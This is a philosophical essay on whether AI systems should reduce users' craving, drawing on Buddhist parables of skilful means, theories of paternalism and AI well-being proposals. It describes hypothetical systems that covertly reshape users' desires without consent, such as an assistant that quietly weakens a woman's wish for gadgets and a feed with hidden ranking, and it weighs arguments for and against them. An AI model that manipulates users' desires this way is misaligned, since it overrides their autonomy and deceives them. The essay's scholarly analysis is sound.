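# Paternalism and desire modification by AI systems that aim to reduce craving

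## Craving, paternalism and the AI systems in question

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices or desires, for their own good and without their consent. Parents practise it every day, and governments practise it when they require seat belts. An AI system that set out to reduce craving would be an unusual case because it would have to change what people want, rather than what they do.

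Recommender systems, which choose and order what people see on social networks and in online shops, can already make someone want something they did not want an hour earlier. A Buddhist essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, calls algorithmic systems "increasingly adept at predicting and shaping" what people want and need. Preference shaping is the general name for any process by which a system changes what its users want, whether or not anyone intended it. A craving-reducing system would shape preferences on purpose, for what its makers believe to be the user's benefit. Whether that counts as help depends partly on what craving is and partly on what one party may do to another's desires. Buddhist teachers have the longest record of addressing the first question, and moral philosophers have usually discussed the second under the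 heading of paternalism.

### Craving in Buddhist teaching and in the clinic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* describes the main goal of Buddhist practice as freedom from suffering, which practitioners reach by coming to see the world as it is. The four noble truths, which tradition places in the Buddha's first sermon, summarize the reasoning.

1. There is suffering. The Pali word, *dukkha*, covers more than the English one: plain pain, the distress of losing what was pleasant, and a subtler unease that comes with clinging to things that change.
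2. Suffering has an origin, which is craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst").
3. Suffering ends when craving ends.
4. A path leads to that end. It has eight parts, among them right view, right speech, right livelihood and right mindfulness.

The sermon gives the practitioner a task for each truth: to understand suffering, abandon craving, realise the end of suffering and develop the path. Readers often compare the scheme to a physician's, with an illness, a cause, a prognosis and a treatment. The comparison helps explain why an engineer might find the scheme attractive, since according to the scheme suffering has a single cause and removing that cause ends it.

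The same sermon divides craving into three kinds. Craving for sense pleasure is the thirst for things like the next cigarette or the next video. Craving for being is the thirst to go on existing, or to become a certain kind of person, such as someone others admire. Craving for non-being is the thirst to be rid of something, including oneself. A man who drinks to feel nothing has this craving even if he doesn't enjoy the drink. Traditional commentators tie the last two kinds to beliefs about eternal life and annihilation, while many modern teachers read them as everyday psychology.

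In the Buddhist account, craving leads to clinging (*upādāna*, a word that also means "fuel"). A pleasant or unpleasant feeling comes first, then craving for more or less of it, and then clinging to whatever seems likely to satisfy the craving. The texts list four things that people cling to: pleasures, views, rules and observances, and the idea of a self. A person can cling to self-improvement as tightly as to tobacco. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related pattern, called the three poisons, in which people try to prolong experiences that seem to strengthen their sense of self, push away those that seem to threaten it, and ignore the rest.

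Non-attachment means having or enjoying things without clinging to them, so a non-attached person can still want things. According to the encyclopedia, even someone who has fully awakened continues to act from lovingkindness, the wish for others to be happy, and compassion, the wish for them to be free from suffering. Buddhist writers call the wish to do something good *chanda*, or wholesome desire, and the wish to be free of craving can be an example of it. So a system that reduced all of a person's wants equally would fail in its aim, on the Buddhist account as on any other.

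Clinicians use "craving" more narrowly. In studies of smoking, drinking or eating, it means a felt urge to consume a particular thing, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the urge's strength. The American Psychiatric Association added craving in this sense to its criteria for substance use disorders in 2013. Both senses apply to a smoker who reaches for a cigarette, but a nicotine patch can lower his clinical score without reducing his thirst for pleasure in general or his thirst to be somebody. A practised meditator might also report a strong urge on a questionnaire while doing nothing to feed it. Evidence that a product lowers clinical craving is therefore not enough to show that it affects *taṇhā*, which has no agreed measure.

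### Paternalism and autonomy

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a definition of paternalism that much of the later literature takes as its starting point. One party, X, acts paternalistically toward another, Y, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

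Advice that leaves the hearer as free as before does not meet the first condition, and a surgeon who operates on a willing patient does not meet the second. The third condition concerns motive, so, oddly, a firm that protects its users from temptation merely to please a regulator is not acting paternalistically. The definition leaves open whether paternalism is wrong, which has to be argued separately.

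Autonomy, which appears in the first condition, is a person's capacity to direct their life by values and reasons they can recognise as their own. Liberty, by contrast, depends on what options others leave open. An influence on desire could leave every option open and still reduce autonomy if it replaced the person's reasons with someone else's. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement.

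Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalists, and Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows the difference. A man is about to step onto a bridge that will not bear him, and there is no time to warn him. The soft paternalist allows a bystander to seize him because he presumably does not know the danger, but holds that he may cross once he knows. Soft paternalists accept interference only when a choice is not properly voluntary or informed, or in order to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists think it can be right to stop the man even when he understands the risk and wants to take it.

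The distinction between soft and hard paternalism is difficult to apply to craving. A smoker usually knows the risks, but it is much less clear whether his next cigarette is fully voluntary, and someone who thinks addiction undermines choice can call a good deal of interference soft. On the Buddhist analysis, nearly everyone acts from craving and a mistaken view of things nearly all the time. If that were enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit almost any interference. Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with the means people choose from interfering with their ends. Seat-belt laws interfere with means, on the assumption that drivers want to survive, whereas a system that reduces a desire for wealth or fame interferes with an end.

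### Who has proposed that AI should reduce suffering

Several people have advocated AI that reduces craving, though they have meant different things by it. In 2008, Somparn Promta and Kenneth Einar Himma distinguished two goals for artificial intelligence: to serve people's sensory desires and survival instincts, as most tools do, or to help people rise above them. On Buddhist grounds, they thought the second goal was more worth pursuing. It is close to reducing craving, but they proposed it as a broad aim rather than a design.

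Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, has made the best-known proposal. In a 2021 article for MIT Technology Review, he claimed that an ethical use of AI must strive to decrease suffering. He develops the argument in *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI* (Hongladarom 2024). He starts with the many AI ethics guidelines, of which one inventory had counted 167 by April 2020, and complains that they list principles such as transparency and fairness without any theory of why those principles belong there. He finds Kant's ethics too formal and abstract to transplant to Asia, and utilitarianism too narrowly concerned with pleasure. He thinks a Buddhist theory does better. He argues that all sentient beings want happiness and want to avoid suffering, and that the only way to avoid suffering permanently is to see that it stems from a misunderstanding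 of reality. Because all cultures share one reality, he concludes, an ethics based on seeing it correctly could serve them all.

Hongladarom does not ask anyone to convert to Buddhism, which he calls impossible and contrary to the Buddha's intention. He points to meditation apps, many of which never mention Buddhism, and says this is fine as long as they do what they are supposed to do.

It is doubtful that this secures much agreement. Nearly everyone will accept that people want to avoid suffering, but far fewer will accept that suffering comes from a mistaken view of reality. The second claim is the one that would give an AI system a reason to change how its users think as well as their circumstances. Hongladarom cites the political theorist Michael Walzer's remark that people who sympathise with a foreign crowd's demand for "justice" start to disagree once somebody defines the word. "Suffering"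 seems to present the same problem. His proposal also concerns the standards by which people should judge AI, and it contains no plan for a system that changes what users want.

*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more technical proposal. It suggests making AI systems act in accordance with human values (alignment) by building four Buddhist-inspired principles into them: mindfulness, emptiness (holding all goals and beliefs as provisional), non-duality (loosening the boundary between self and other) and boundless care. The prompt for boundless care, the principle relevant here, tells the model to prioritize "alleviating suffering as the foundational criterion for interpreting rules", to apply rules flexibly and to let its compassion grow with its capabilities.

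Laukkonen and colleagues tested their prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts, and ran each under seven conditions: unaltered, with a prompt for each of the four principles, with a two-stage variant of the emptiness prompt, and with all four principles combined. The average safety score, out of 100, was 59.4 for the unaltered requests, 71.6 with boundless care and 74.7 with the combination. The emptiness prompt alone scored 64.7, which was not a statistically significant gain.

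These numbers call for caution because GPT-4o also did the grading, and 40 per cent of the grade went to depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, which are close to what the contemplative prompts ask for. The researchers also did not compare these prompts with an equally long prompt based on a different moral outlook. The pilot gives some reason to think that such instructions change a model's answers, but no evidence about whether users crave less afterwards, which the researchers did not set out to measure.

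In a more relevant sample exchange, a user asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. The model declines and suggests honest conversation under both the plain and the combined prompt. Under the combined prompt, it also tells him that people cling to fixed ideas about relationships, that this grasping increases suffering, and that he might observe his fear and attachment without acting on them. Many people would call this good advice, but it is also, in a small way, an unrequested attempt to weaken a desire he had asked for help satisfying.

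The paper's formal sketch of boundless care also leaves room for changing people's desires. It uses active inference, a framework that models an agent as constantly predicting what it will observe and acting to reduce its errors. The system tracks a variable *w* for the well-being of others, and a precision parameter, γ_w, sets how much weight it gives to evidence about *w*. Raising γ_w for signs of distress makes the system treat other people's suffering as an error it must reduce. The formula does not specify whether the system should do this by improving a person's circumstances or by altering the person's wants until the same circumstances no longer hurt. Laukkonen and colleagues do say that the system must learn when suffering is natural and necessary for a longer-term goal, as in raising a child, the relationship that gives the word "paternalism" its meaning. They also warn against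 compassion without wisdom, in which the helper becomes attached to being the helper, and their grading instructions reward guidance that does not infantilise people.

### Three cases

None of these proposals describes a working product, so three imaginary ones will help to keep the discussion concrete.

The *coach* is an app that a smoker chooses to install to help him quit, and that he can delete. It asks about his urges, suggests exercises when they come and records his progress. By Dworkin's second condition, it does not treat him paternalistically as long as it addresses only his smoking and uses only methods he has agreed to. If it also began to work on his drinking because drinking is bad for him, that conclusion would need to be reconsidered.

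The *assistant* is a general chatbot whose maker has given it the aim of reducing its users' craving. People use it for recipes, tax questions and help with code. Suppose a woman asks which new phone to buy. The assistant compares the models accurately, then asks what she hopes a new phone will change. Over several months of such exchanges, her desire for new gadgets fades. She agreed to use a chatbot but never asked for help with her cravings.

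The *feed* is a recommender on a social network that ranks tempting posts lower, and nobody has told its users. Most feeds run on engagement optimisation: their makers tune them to maximise clicks, time spent or return visits. This one estimates how strongly each post will tempt a particular user, whether with trainers, gambling or other people's holidays, and lowers its rank accordingly. It removes no posts, and anyone can still find them by searching.

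Criticism of feeds in the Buddhist literature has so far addressed ordinary ones, not those designed to reduce craving. Bryce Goodman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, objects to the commercial harvesting of behavioural data mainly because it distorts perception and worsens ignorance, craving and aversion. The encyclopedia also reports the view of Gunter Bombaerts and colleagues that attention is a practice that a person can do well or badly, and not merely a scarce commodity to be protected. A feed that reduced craving by silently removing temptations might seem to answer Goodman's objection, but it would also leave the user with less to resist, so it is not obvious that she would have practised anything.

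### Four positions

People who think about such systems fall roughly into four groups, according to what they would let a system do. Some would let it weaken a harmful craving without asking the person first, if doing so leaves that person better off. Others would have it teach, encourage and advise, but leave the work of letting go to the person. A third group would let it change a desire only when the person has asked for the change. The last group would have it leave desires alone, because they think an AI system should help people with what they want and should not set non-attachment as a goal for them.

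## The case for steering people for their own good

Defenders of steering argue that if craving distorts a person's judgement, it also distorts the judgement he would use to decide whether to give the craving up, so a helper who waits for his consent may wait forever. They conclude that someone who sees the harm clearly and cares about him may begin to change the desire before he agrees. Several well-known Buddhist stories follow this pattern, and in the most important one the Buddha does the steering.

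### Nanda and the nymphs

The *Nanda Sutta* (Ud 3:2) comes from the Udāna, a collection in the Pali canon, the oldest complete set of Buddhist scriptures. Nanda, the Buddha's half-brother, is a monk who tells many of the other monks that he is going to give up monastic life. The Buddha sends for him and asks why. Nanda says that as he was leaving home, a young woman of his clan, her hair half-combed, glanced up at him and told him to hurry back, and that he keeps remembering it.

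The Buddha takes Nanda by the arm instead of arguing with him, and they vanish from the monastery and reappear in a heaven where about 500 "dove-footed nymphs" are waiting on Sakka, the ruler of the gods. The Buddha asks which is lovelier, the young woman or the nymphs. Nanda answers that she is like a cauterised monkey with its ears and nose cut off compared to the nymphs. The Buddha tells him to take joy and personally guarantees him 500 nymphs. On those terms, Nanda is happy to remain a monk.

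Nanda's companions at the monastery hear about this and start calling him a hired hand who has been bought and lives the holy life for the sake of nymphs. Ashamed and disgusted, he goes off to live alone and practises hard, and before long he becomes an arahant, a person who has ended craving and will not be reborn. The next morning he comes to release the Buddha from the promise. The Buddha replies that the promise ended when Nanda's mind stopped clinging.

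Nanda could not yet want the end of craving, so the Buddha used a stronger craving to dislodge a weaker one. The other monks' contempt then made Nanda embarrassed by the stronger craving, though it is unclear from the story how they heard about it or whether the Buddha expected them to. Buddhists call this kind of device skilful means (*upāya*), a teaching fitted to the hearer's present condition that may not be literally true or may hide its final aim.

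Aśvaghoṣa, an Indian poet, told a rougher version in the *Saundarananda*, a Sanskrit epic that the Pandit Project, an online database, dates to about 150 CE. In this version Nanda is still a layman at the start, and the woman is his wife, Sundarī. In *Canto 5*, whose title means "Nanda is caused to go forth", the Buddha hands Nanda an alms bowl. Nanda edges away towards home, still holding it, but the Buddha blocks his path. Aśvaghoṣa explains that some people need only a slight prompt to free themselves, but Nanda needs outside help because he becomes absorbed in whomever he depends on. The Buddha preaches to him about death and passion, and Nanda, his heart sinking, agrees to become a monk. When the monk Ānanda calls him forward, Nanda says, "I won't go forth." The Buddha lectures him again and he gives in. Ānanda leads him off writhing and shaves his head while he weeps.

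An old commentary on the Dhammapada, a book of verses in the Pali canon, describes a subtler form of the same trick. In *The Story about the Elder Nanda*, as translated on the website Ancient Buddhist Texts, the Buddha doesn't take his bowl back from Nanda, who is too reverent to mention it and follows him "much against his own will".

The publisher's blurb for *Handsome Nanda*, Linda Covill's English translation of Ashva·ghosha's epic, acknowledges that the Buddha's "strong-arm and seductive tactics" might suggest a forced and dishonest conversion. The Clay Sanskrit Library's introduction to the poem offers a more sympathetic reading, in which lust is Nanda's illness and the Buddha is his doctor. Nanda does ask for help with his desires ("Great physician, prescribe a remedy!"), but only five cantos after others have shaved his head and made him a monk against his will.

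### The burning house and the pebble

The most famous example of skilful means is in the third chapter of the Lotus Sutra, a scripture of the Mahāyāna, the dominant branch of Buddhism in East Asia. A rich man's house is on fire with his children inside. He calls to them, but they are absorbed in their games and don't understand the danger. Knowing what they like, he tells them that there are carts to play with outside, drawn by sheep, deer or bullocks, and they run out. He then gives each child a far grander cart than any he had described. The father stands for the Buddha, the children for ordinary people and the fire for the suffering of existence.

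In Kern's *Saddharma Pundarika* (1884), an early English translation, the Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father is guilty of a falsehood. Śāriputra says no, because the children received better carts than the father had promised and also kept their lives. He adds that the father would not have been a liar even if he had given them no cart, since he intended from the start to save them by some device. This last argument is much more radical, because it would excuse a false statement on the basis of the speaker's purpose alone.

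A later chapter of the Lotus Sutra presents a harder case. Some of a physician's sons have swallowed poison that has clouded their minds, and they refuse the antidote. He leaves it with them, goes away and has a messenger tell them he is dead. Grief brings them to their senses, they take the medicine, and he comes home. Kin Cheung, a scholar of religion, examines both parables in *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya* (Cheung 2015). He notes that the sutra also clears the physician, although the physician plainly arranged a lie, and that the father who promised carts in the earlier parable has the better defence.

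In these stories the helper never profits from the deception. *Appropriate Means*, an essay on the website Buddhism Today, makes it part of the definition of skilful means that it is always for someone else's benefit, and adds that the Lotus Sutra has no example of a person setting aside a principle for his own gain. Even if its users became calmer, a company that lowered their craving for rival products would fail that test.

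People who defend steering also cite a simile from the Majjhima Nikāya, another collection in the Pali canon, though it supports them less than they might hope. The leader of a rival sect tries to trap the Buddha by sending Prince Abhaya to ask whether he would ever say anything unwelcome. If the Buddha says yes, he seems no better than anyone else, and if he says no, his listeners can quote his harsh words about his cousin Devadatta. The Buddha asks the prince what he would do if the baby on his lap put a stick or a piece of gravel in its mouth. In the translation *To Prince Abhaya*, the prince says he would take the object out, "even if it meant drawing blood", because he has sympathy for the child.

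The Buddha uses this simile to explain when he speaks, although taken alone it sounds like permission to use force. As the Association for Insight Meditation summarises the discourse, he would state unpleasant truths "in due season if necessary and profitable". Cheung quotes the translator Thanissaro Bhikkhu's observation that the Buddha sorts statements by whether they are true, beneficial and pleasing, and doesn't consider that one might be untrue yet beneficial. The simile therefore supports a doctor who gives bad news bluntly, but not the physician who faked his death. Aśvaghoṣa also applies almost the same image, of a nurse taking soil out of an infant's mouth, to sharp words, although in his poem a forced head-shaving follows.

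Asaṅga, a Mahāyāna philosopher of about the fourth century, went furthest in turning such stories into a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an advanced practitioner moved by compassion may break the ordinary precepts when doing so would prevent more suffering than keeping them. They may lie to save someone's life, steal back what a thief has taken from a monastery, or overthrow a wicked king. They may even kill a bandit who is about to murder many holy people, partly to spare the bandit aeons in hell. Asaṅga sometimes makes harshness a duty. A bodhisattva (someone on the way to becoming a Buddha) is at fault if they see that severe means would help people but hold back to spare them unhappiness.

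He grants this licence only if the compassion extends to the person on the receiving end, so he rules out acting from hatred. Most of his examples concern serious harm that somebody is about to do. The example closest to changing a desire involves a man who has fallen in with bad company. A bodhisattva may speak ill of the friends to him so that they don't corrupt him. The precepts normally forbid such divisive speech, but the man can hear it and answer.

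### Soft paternalism applied to desires

Modern philosophers can make much the same argument without religious premises by extending soft paternalism from choices to desires. On this view, some desires are no more voluntary than the unwarned man's step onto Mill's unsafe bridge. A smoker's craving persists whatever he thinks of it, and a gambler's may come more from the machine's design than from anything he values. Weakening such a desire might restore a person's control over his life. Proponents can add that his present refusal of help should count for less than usual because the desire clouds his judgment.

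In *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023), Nir Ben-Moshe calls paternalism internal when the person is mistaken by a standard within his own outlook, including that of his "true" or "ideal" self, and external when the standard lies wholly outside it. A smoker who wants to be healthy is mistaken about his next cigarette by his own standard, while a man who still loves fame after long reflection is mistaken only by someone else's. Steering looks most defensible in the smoker's case. But "ideal self" is vague enough that a confident helper can read almost any improvement into it. In the *Saundarananda*, the Buddha could say that Nanda's ideal self wished to be a monk, and no evidence in Canto 5 would count against that claim.

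Charles Goodman's *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra* (2011) raises a related difficulty. The sutra's examples concern children and poisoned men, whom nearly anyone would deceive to save their lives, but its conclusions extend to normal adults. Goodman explains this extension by the Mahāyāna view that ordinary people are so irrational that they resemble the insane in the relevant way. He thinks recent psychology supports this low estimate better than it supports Kant's insistence on treating others as rational. He thinks some spiritual teachers may be allowed to deceive students for the students' benefit, but he does not extend this permission to governments because he considers politicians unqualified for such power.

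The psychological evidence seems too weak to support that conclusion. Cheung cites Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the "nudge", for the claim that people choose well when they have experience, good information and prompt feedback, and badly when the effects come slowly, as in a choice between fruit and ice cream. That is a reason to distrust particular choices, but it does not show that a person who misjudges ice cream cannot decide whether she wants help with her appetite.

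Another of Thaler and Sunstein's arguments applies directly to the feed, the recommender that quietly ranks tempting posts lower. Somebody has to decide where the food goes in a cafeteria, and an item's position can increase how often people choose it by 25 per cent. Since every arrangement influences customers, they argue, the manager may as well choose one that is good for them. A feed also has to put something at the top, and it is hard to see why an order that tempts people less should be more intrusive than one that tempts them more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an ordinary feed doesn't change people's desires. However, Thaler and Sunstein also want such influence to be transparent and to leave people their options, and the designers of this feed have told nobody about the ranking.

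### A well-being mode for chatbots

Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar and two colleagues apply the idea of the caring parent to machine learning in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026). They object that models learn to please people at the end of each turn, because human raters compare possible answers and training teaches the model to produce the kind they prefer. This works for summaries and code, but less well for someone who repeatedly asks whether an ambiguous romantic signal means anything. Each comforting reply earns a good rating, and after some weeks of them the user has put off looking honestly at the situation.

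Some proponents of steering point out that a diligent parent does not give in to every request for sweets, and a good mentor does not praise every idea. They want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Developers could reward individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, or train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive option would be to follow up with users and favour the conversations that left them with less regret.

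Anderson and colleagues describe a tension between user choice and AI guidance. Heavy-handed guidance makes people resist and leave, but a chatbot that simply defers to its users may not serve them either. Anderson and colleagues cite research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety. They resolve the tension mostly in favour of choice. The user chooses whether the system acts as a concierge (do it), collaborator (think with me) or coach (challenge me). A model that disagrees must give a brief reason tied to the user's own goals or to the evidence, and the user can overrule it.

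So their proposal keeps a parent's concern but gives up most of a parent's power, because it asks users to opt in, and no parent asks a child to opt in before refusing sweets. It differs greatly from what the Buddha did to Nanda. They concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people. Someone who turns on a well-being mode also has not said which of his desires it may weaken. A system that developers reward for lower regret could succeed either by helping him get what he wanted or by bringing him to want it less. Tying the system's disagreement to his stated goals reduces this problem, but months of conversation can change those goals too.

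### How well the analogy holds

Nanda's story is the best precedent defenders of steering have, so it is worth checking whether it fits the case of the hypothetical assistant that talks a woman out of wanting new gadgets.

Within the story, the Buddha's promise was probably true. Buddhists traditionally hold that good conduct leads to rebirth in pleasant realms, including heavens, so a diligent monk might reasonably have expected his nymphs. The promise was never tested, because Nanda no longer wanted them by the time it was due to be kept. The Buddha misled him about the purpose of the promise, which is a lesser fault than the physician's false report of his own death. The assistant hasn't lied either, since it compares the phones accurately.

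Nanda saw every step of his training, but he didn't understand what was being done to him because he thought the training was for the sake of nymphs. Still, he had some warning, since he belonged to an order of monks whose declared purpose was to end craving, and its founder had made him the promise. The woman went to a chatbot for recipes and help with her tax return, so she had no reason to expect it to try to change her desires.

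In the Udāna, Nanda is free to leave. He has already announced that he is going, and nobody threatens or forbids him; the Buddha changes his wish to go. In the *Saundarananda*, he cannot get past the Buddha in the road, and when he refuses aloud he gets another lecture. The Udāna is therefore the better precedent for a defender of steering. The woman can close the chatbot whenever she likes, but she has no reason to, because she doesn't know there is anything to get away from.

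The Buddha redirected Nanda's lust and the other monks shamed him, but Nanda ended his craving by practising alone. This matters a good deal to Buddhists who think nobody can end another person's craving. The woman's desire for gadgets, by contrast, fades over several months without any effort she would recognise as her own.

Nanda endorsed the result when he released the Buddha from the promise. It is hard to say whether approval from a person whom the treatment has already changed can justify the treatment. The Buddha's admirers also preserved the story, and they would have been less likely to write a sutra about a monk who felt cheated by a similar promise and went home angry. No one in the Udāna asks the woman with the half-combed hair, who had told Nanda to hurry back, what she thought of the result.

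### Who knows enough to steer

The main objection is that these stories depend on a helper who cannot be mistaken. The Buddha tells Nanda that he has comprehended Nanda's awareness with his own, and the father at the fire knows exactly which toys will bring his children out. Without that knowledge, promising Nanda nymphs would be a reckless appeal to a young man's lust. According to Cheung, the Buddhism scholar Peggy Morgan treats skilful means as an attribute of beings already perfect in ethics and insight, and Damien Keown, another scholar of Buddhism, warns that readers should interpret such examples and not simply imitate them. One sutra on the subject ends with an instruction to keep it from inferior people.

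Cheung replies that ordinary people help one another all the time with much less knowledge, and that they sometimes have a duty to. For example, you catch a falling child before asking questions. He also gives a harder case from medicine, in which the psychotherapist Milton Erickson treated a patient who was threatening suicide and fixated on the gap between her front teeth. Erickson persuaded her to use the gap in an odd way that helped her win over a man she liked. According to Cheung, the plan would have failed if Erickson had revealed his intentions.

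But Cheung does not give helpers a general permission to steer people. He asks them to consider what they don't know about how to help and about the person they are helping. An Italian aid project in Zambia neglected both when it grew tomatoes on fertile land without finding out why the local people didn't, and hippos ate the crop overnight. The Zen teacher Bernie Glassman asked homeless people what they needed and learned that they cared more about childcare and receiving letters and phone calls than about jobs. Cheung also imagines a friend who keeps postponing her plan to stop smoking, and asks whether you should falsely tell her that the man she likes won't date smokers. He says only that it depends on your assessment of her.

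AI systems have much better information about how to influence a person than about what would be good for him. A recommender may have better information about a user's weaknesses than his friends do, since it records what he clicks on at two in the morning. This information makes steering effective, but early evidence on whether AI systems can identify what is good for a user is discouraging. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI but were no better off for it.

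Parents and doctors also work under limits that help to excuse their mistakes. They deal with one person at a time and usually see the consequences, and a doctor who restrains a patient may have to justify it to colleagues or a court. An error in the assistant's idea of a good life would affect all of its users at once, and those whose desires it had changed might be the least likely to complain. Cheung's reply works best where the danger is plain and there is no time to ask, so it could help defend a chatbot talking to a user in a crisis. It is much harder to apply to a woman choosing a phone, because she is in no danger and the assistant has months to ask her.

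## The case that liberation must be one's own work

According to several early Buddhist texts, no one can free another person from craving, not even the Buddha. Defenders of steering and their critics both tend to assume that a helper who knew enough could do this, and they argue about how much he has to know and whether he needs permission.

### The road to Rājagaha

The fullest statement is in *To Gaṇaka Moggallāna*, a discourse in the Majjhima Nikāya. Gaṇaka Moggallāna is an accountant, and apprentices in his profession learn by steps, beginning with counting to ten. He asks whether the Buddha's training has steps too, and the Buddha says it does. A monk first keeps the rules of conduct, then learns to guard his senses, eat moderately, stay wakeful and remain alert in everything he does. He then sits down in a secluded place and clears his mind of greed, ill will, drowsiness, restlessness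 and doubt, so that he can enter deeper states of meditation.

The accountant then asks whether all the Buddha's students reach the goal. The Buddha answers that some do and some don't. The accountant asks why, since the goal and the path both exist and the Buddha is there as a guide. The Buddha asks him to imagine two men who want to go to Rājagaha, a city the accountant knows the way to. The accountant gives both men the same directions, but one arrives safely and the other takes a wrong road and ends up in the west. The accountant says he can't do anything about that, because he only shows the way, and the Buddha replies that he is in the same position.

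Two verses of the Dhammapada make the point more briefly. Verse 165 ends, in Thanissaro's translation (*Attavagga*), "No one purifies another. No other purifies one." These two sentences translate a single Pali phrase, which carries both meanings according to a note in IntraText's *Dhammapada*. Verse 276 begins, in Buddharakkhita's translation (*Maggavagga*), "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way."

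*The Great Total Unbinding Discourse* recounts the Buddha's last months. He is eighty and has just recovered from a severe illness. His attendant Ānanda admits that he had taken comfort in the thought that the Buddha would not die without leaving some instruction about the order of monks. The Buddha asks what more the monks want from him, since he has taught them without holding anything back and does not think of himself as governing them. He tells them to be their own island and refuge, and also to take the Dhamma, his teaching, as their refuge. He explains that they do both by observing their body, feelings, mind and mental qualities. So a monk who is his own refuge still has a teacher's help, because he is doing what the teacher taught.

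Many modern readers find a more radical self-reliance in the discourse to the Kālāmas. These townspeople have heard visiting teachers contradict one another, and they ask the Buddha which of them is telling the truth. He tells them not to go by tradition, scripture, inference or the thought that someone is their teacher, but to abandon a quality when they know for themselves that it leads to harm. Soma subtitled his translation, *Kalama Sutta*, "The Buddha's Charter of Free Inquiry". Piya Tan, another translator, objects to that label and thinks the discourse may be the most misquoted of all Buddhist texts.

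The objectors have the stronger argument. Thanissaro points out in *Kalama Sutta* that the Buddha does not let people follow their own preferences either. They must test a view by what happens when they act on it, then check their findings against the experience of wise people. Bodhi adds in *A Look at the Kalama Sutta* that the Kālāmas were not yet disciples, so the Buddha gave them advice that did not depend on trusting him. He did expect disciples to start with faith, which personal insight would later fulfil. The discourse therefore lends little support to a system that treats a user's current wants as beyond question. A teacher may tell people that greed is hurting them, and in this discourse the Buddha gets the Kālāmas to say so themselves.

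### The argument from insight

According to these passages, nobody can free another person. The reasons are scattered across them, but one can assemble them into a four-step argument.

1. Craving rests on ignorance. People thirst for things because they take them to be lasting, satisfying or truly their own.
2. Craving ends when that ignorance ends, and ignorance ends through insight, which means seeing that things are none of these.
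3. Insight is something a person must see for himself.
4. So another person can supply conditions for the end of craving, such as instruction or a quiet place to practise, but cannot supply the end of craving itself.

Verses 277 to 279 of the Dhammapada support the link between insight and craving. In Thanissaro's translation, *Maggavagga*, people grow disenchanted when they see "with discernment" that everything conditioned is inconstant and stressful, and that nothing is self. Knowing the doctrine is not enough to bring this about. A pupil can memorise a mathematical proof without seeing why the theorem is true, and a smoker can sincerely agree that no cigarette satisfies for long and still want another.

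However, the argument has a gap. Insight has to occur in a person's own mind, but it doesn't follow that nobody else can bring it about. Nobody can understand a proof for a pupil, for example, but a very good teacher can make it almost certain that the pupil will understand it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no outside influence is ever sufficient for insight. The story of the two travellers supports this premise only for giving directions, since the same directions got one man to Rājagaha and not the other. A guide could also walk beside the traveller or put him on a cart. The Buddha evidently thought that insight had no equivalent of the cart, and Buddhist teachers' mixed results since then suggest that he was right about teaching. But those results are evidence about the methods teachers have had so far, and don't prove that every possible method would fail.

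The argument also doesn't forbid anything. It is about causes, so if nobody can free another person, those who try will fail, but it doesn't follow that they do wrong. Someone who accepts the argument might even use it to defend interference, since it gives such weight to conditions. He could hide a smoker's cigarettes or, like the Buddha with Nanda, promise a monk nymphs to keep him in training, and leave the insight to the person concerned. A defender of steering can therefore accept verse 165, but he can no longer count another person's liberation as the benefit that justifies his intrusion. He can count only better conditions for liberation, which may not lead to it.

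### Lowering craving with a drug

Semaglutide, a weekly injection for diabetes and obesity that mimics the gut hormone GLP-1, seems to reduce craving for alcohol, which suggests that insight is not the only thing that can reduce craving. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults who met the criteria for the disorder either semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None was seeking treatment, and the researchers excluded anyone who was already trying to drink less.

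Each week the participants rated their craving on a scale from 0 to 30. Both groups started at about 12, and craving fell significantly more on semaglutide than on placebo. The standardised effect was 0.39 (researchers conventionally call 0.30 medium and 0.50 large). The people on semaglutide also drank less on drinking days, but they did not drink on fewer days, and their average per calendar day was not significantly lower than the placebo group's. Hendershot and colleagues classed craving as an exploratory outcome, so the result is best treated as a promising lead.

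Later trials mostly point the same way. Researchers in Copenhagen gave weekly semaglutide or a placebo to 108 people with obesity who were seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder, and offered all of them cognitive behavioural therapy. Over 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo, according to AJMC's *GLP-1s Reduce Heavy Drinking Days in Patients With Obesity, Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). Self-reported craving also fell further on semaglutide, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking*, although 20 of the 108 participants did not finish the trial.

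A trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 people gave more mixed results. According to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026), the tablets did not significantly reduce craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory, which was the main outcome, but they did reduce craving in daily life. However, people on the placebo were unusually good at guessing that they were on it, which may have influenced how they rated their cravings.

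Participants in these trials did not have to learn anything about impermanence. The drugs probably work through the brain's reward system. The review *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* cites a study in which exenatide, a related drug, weakened the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

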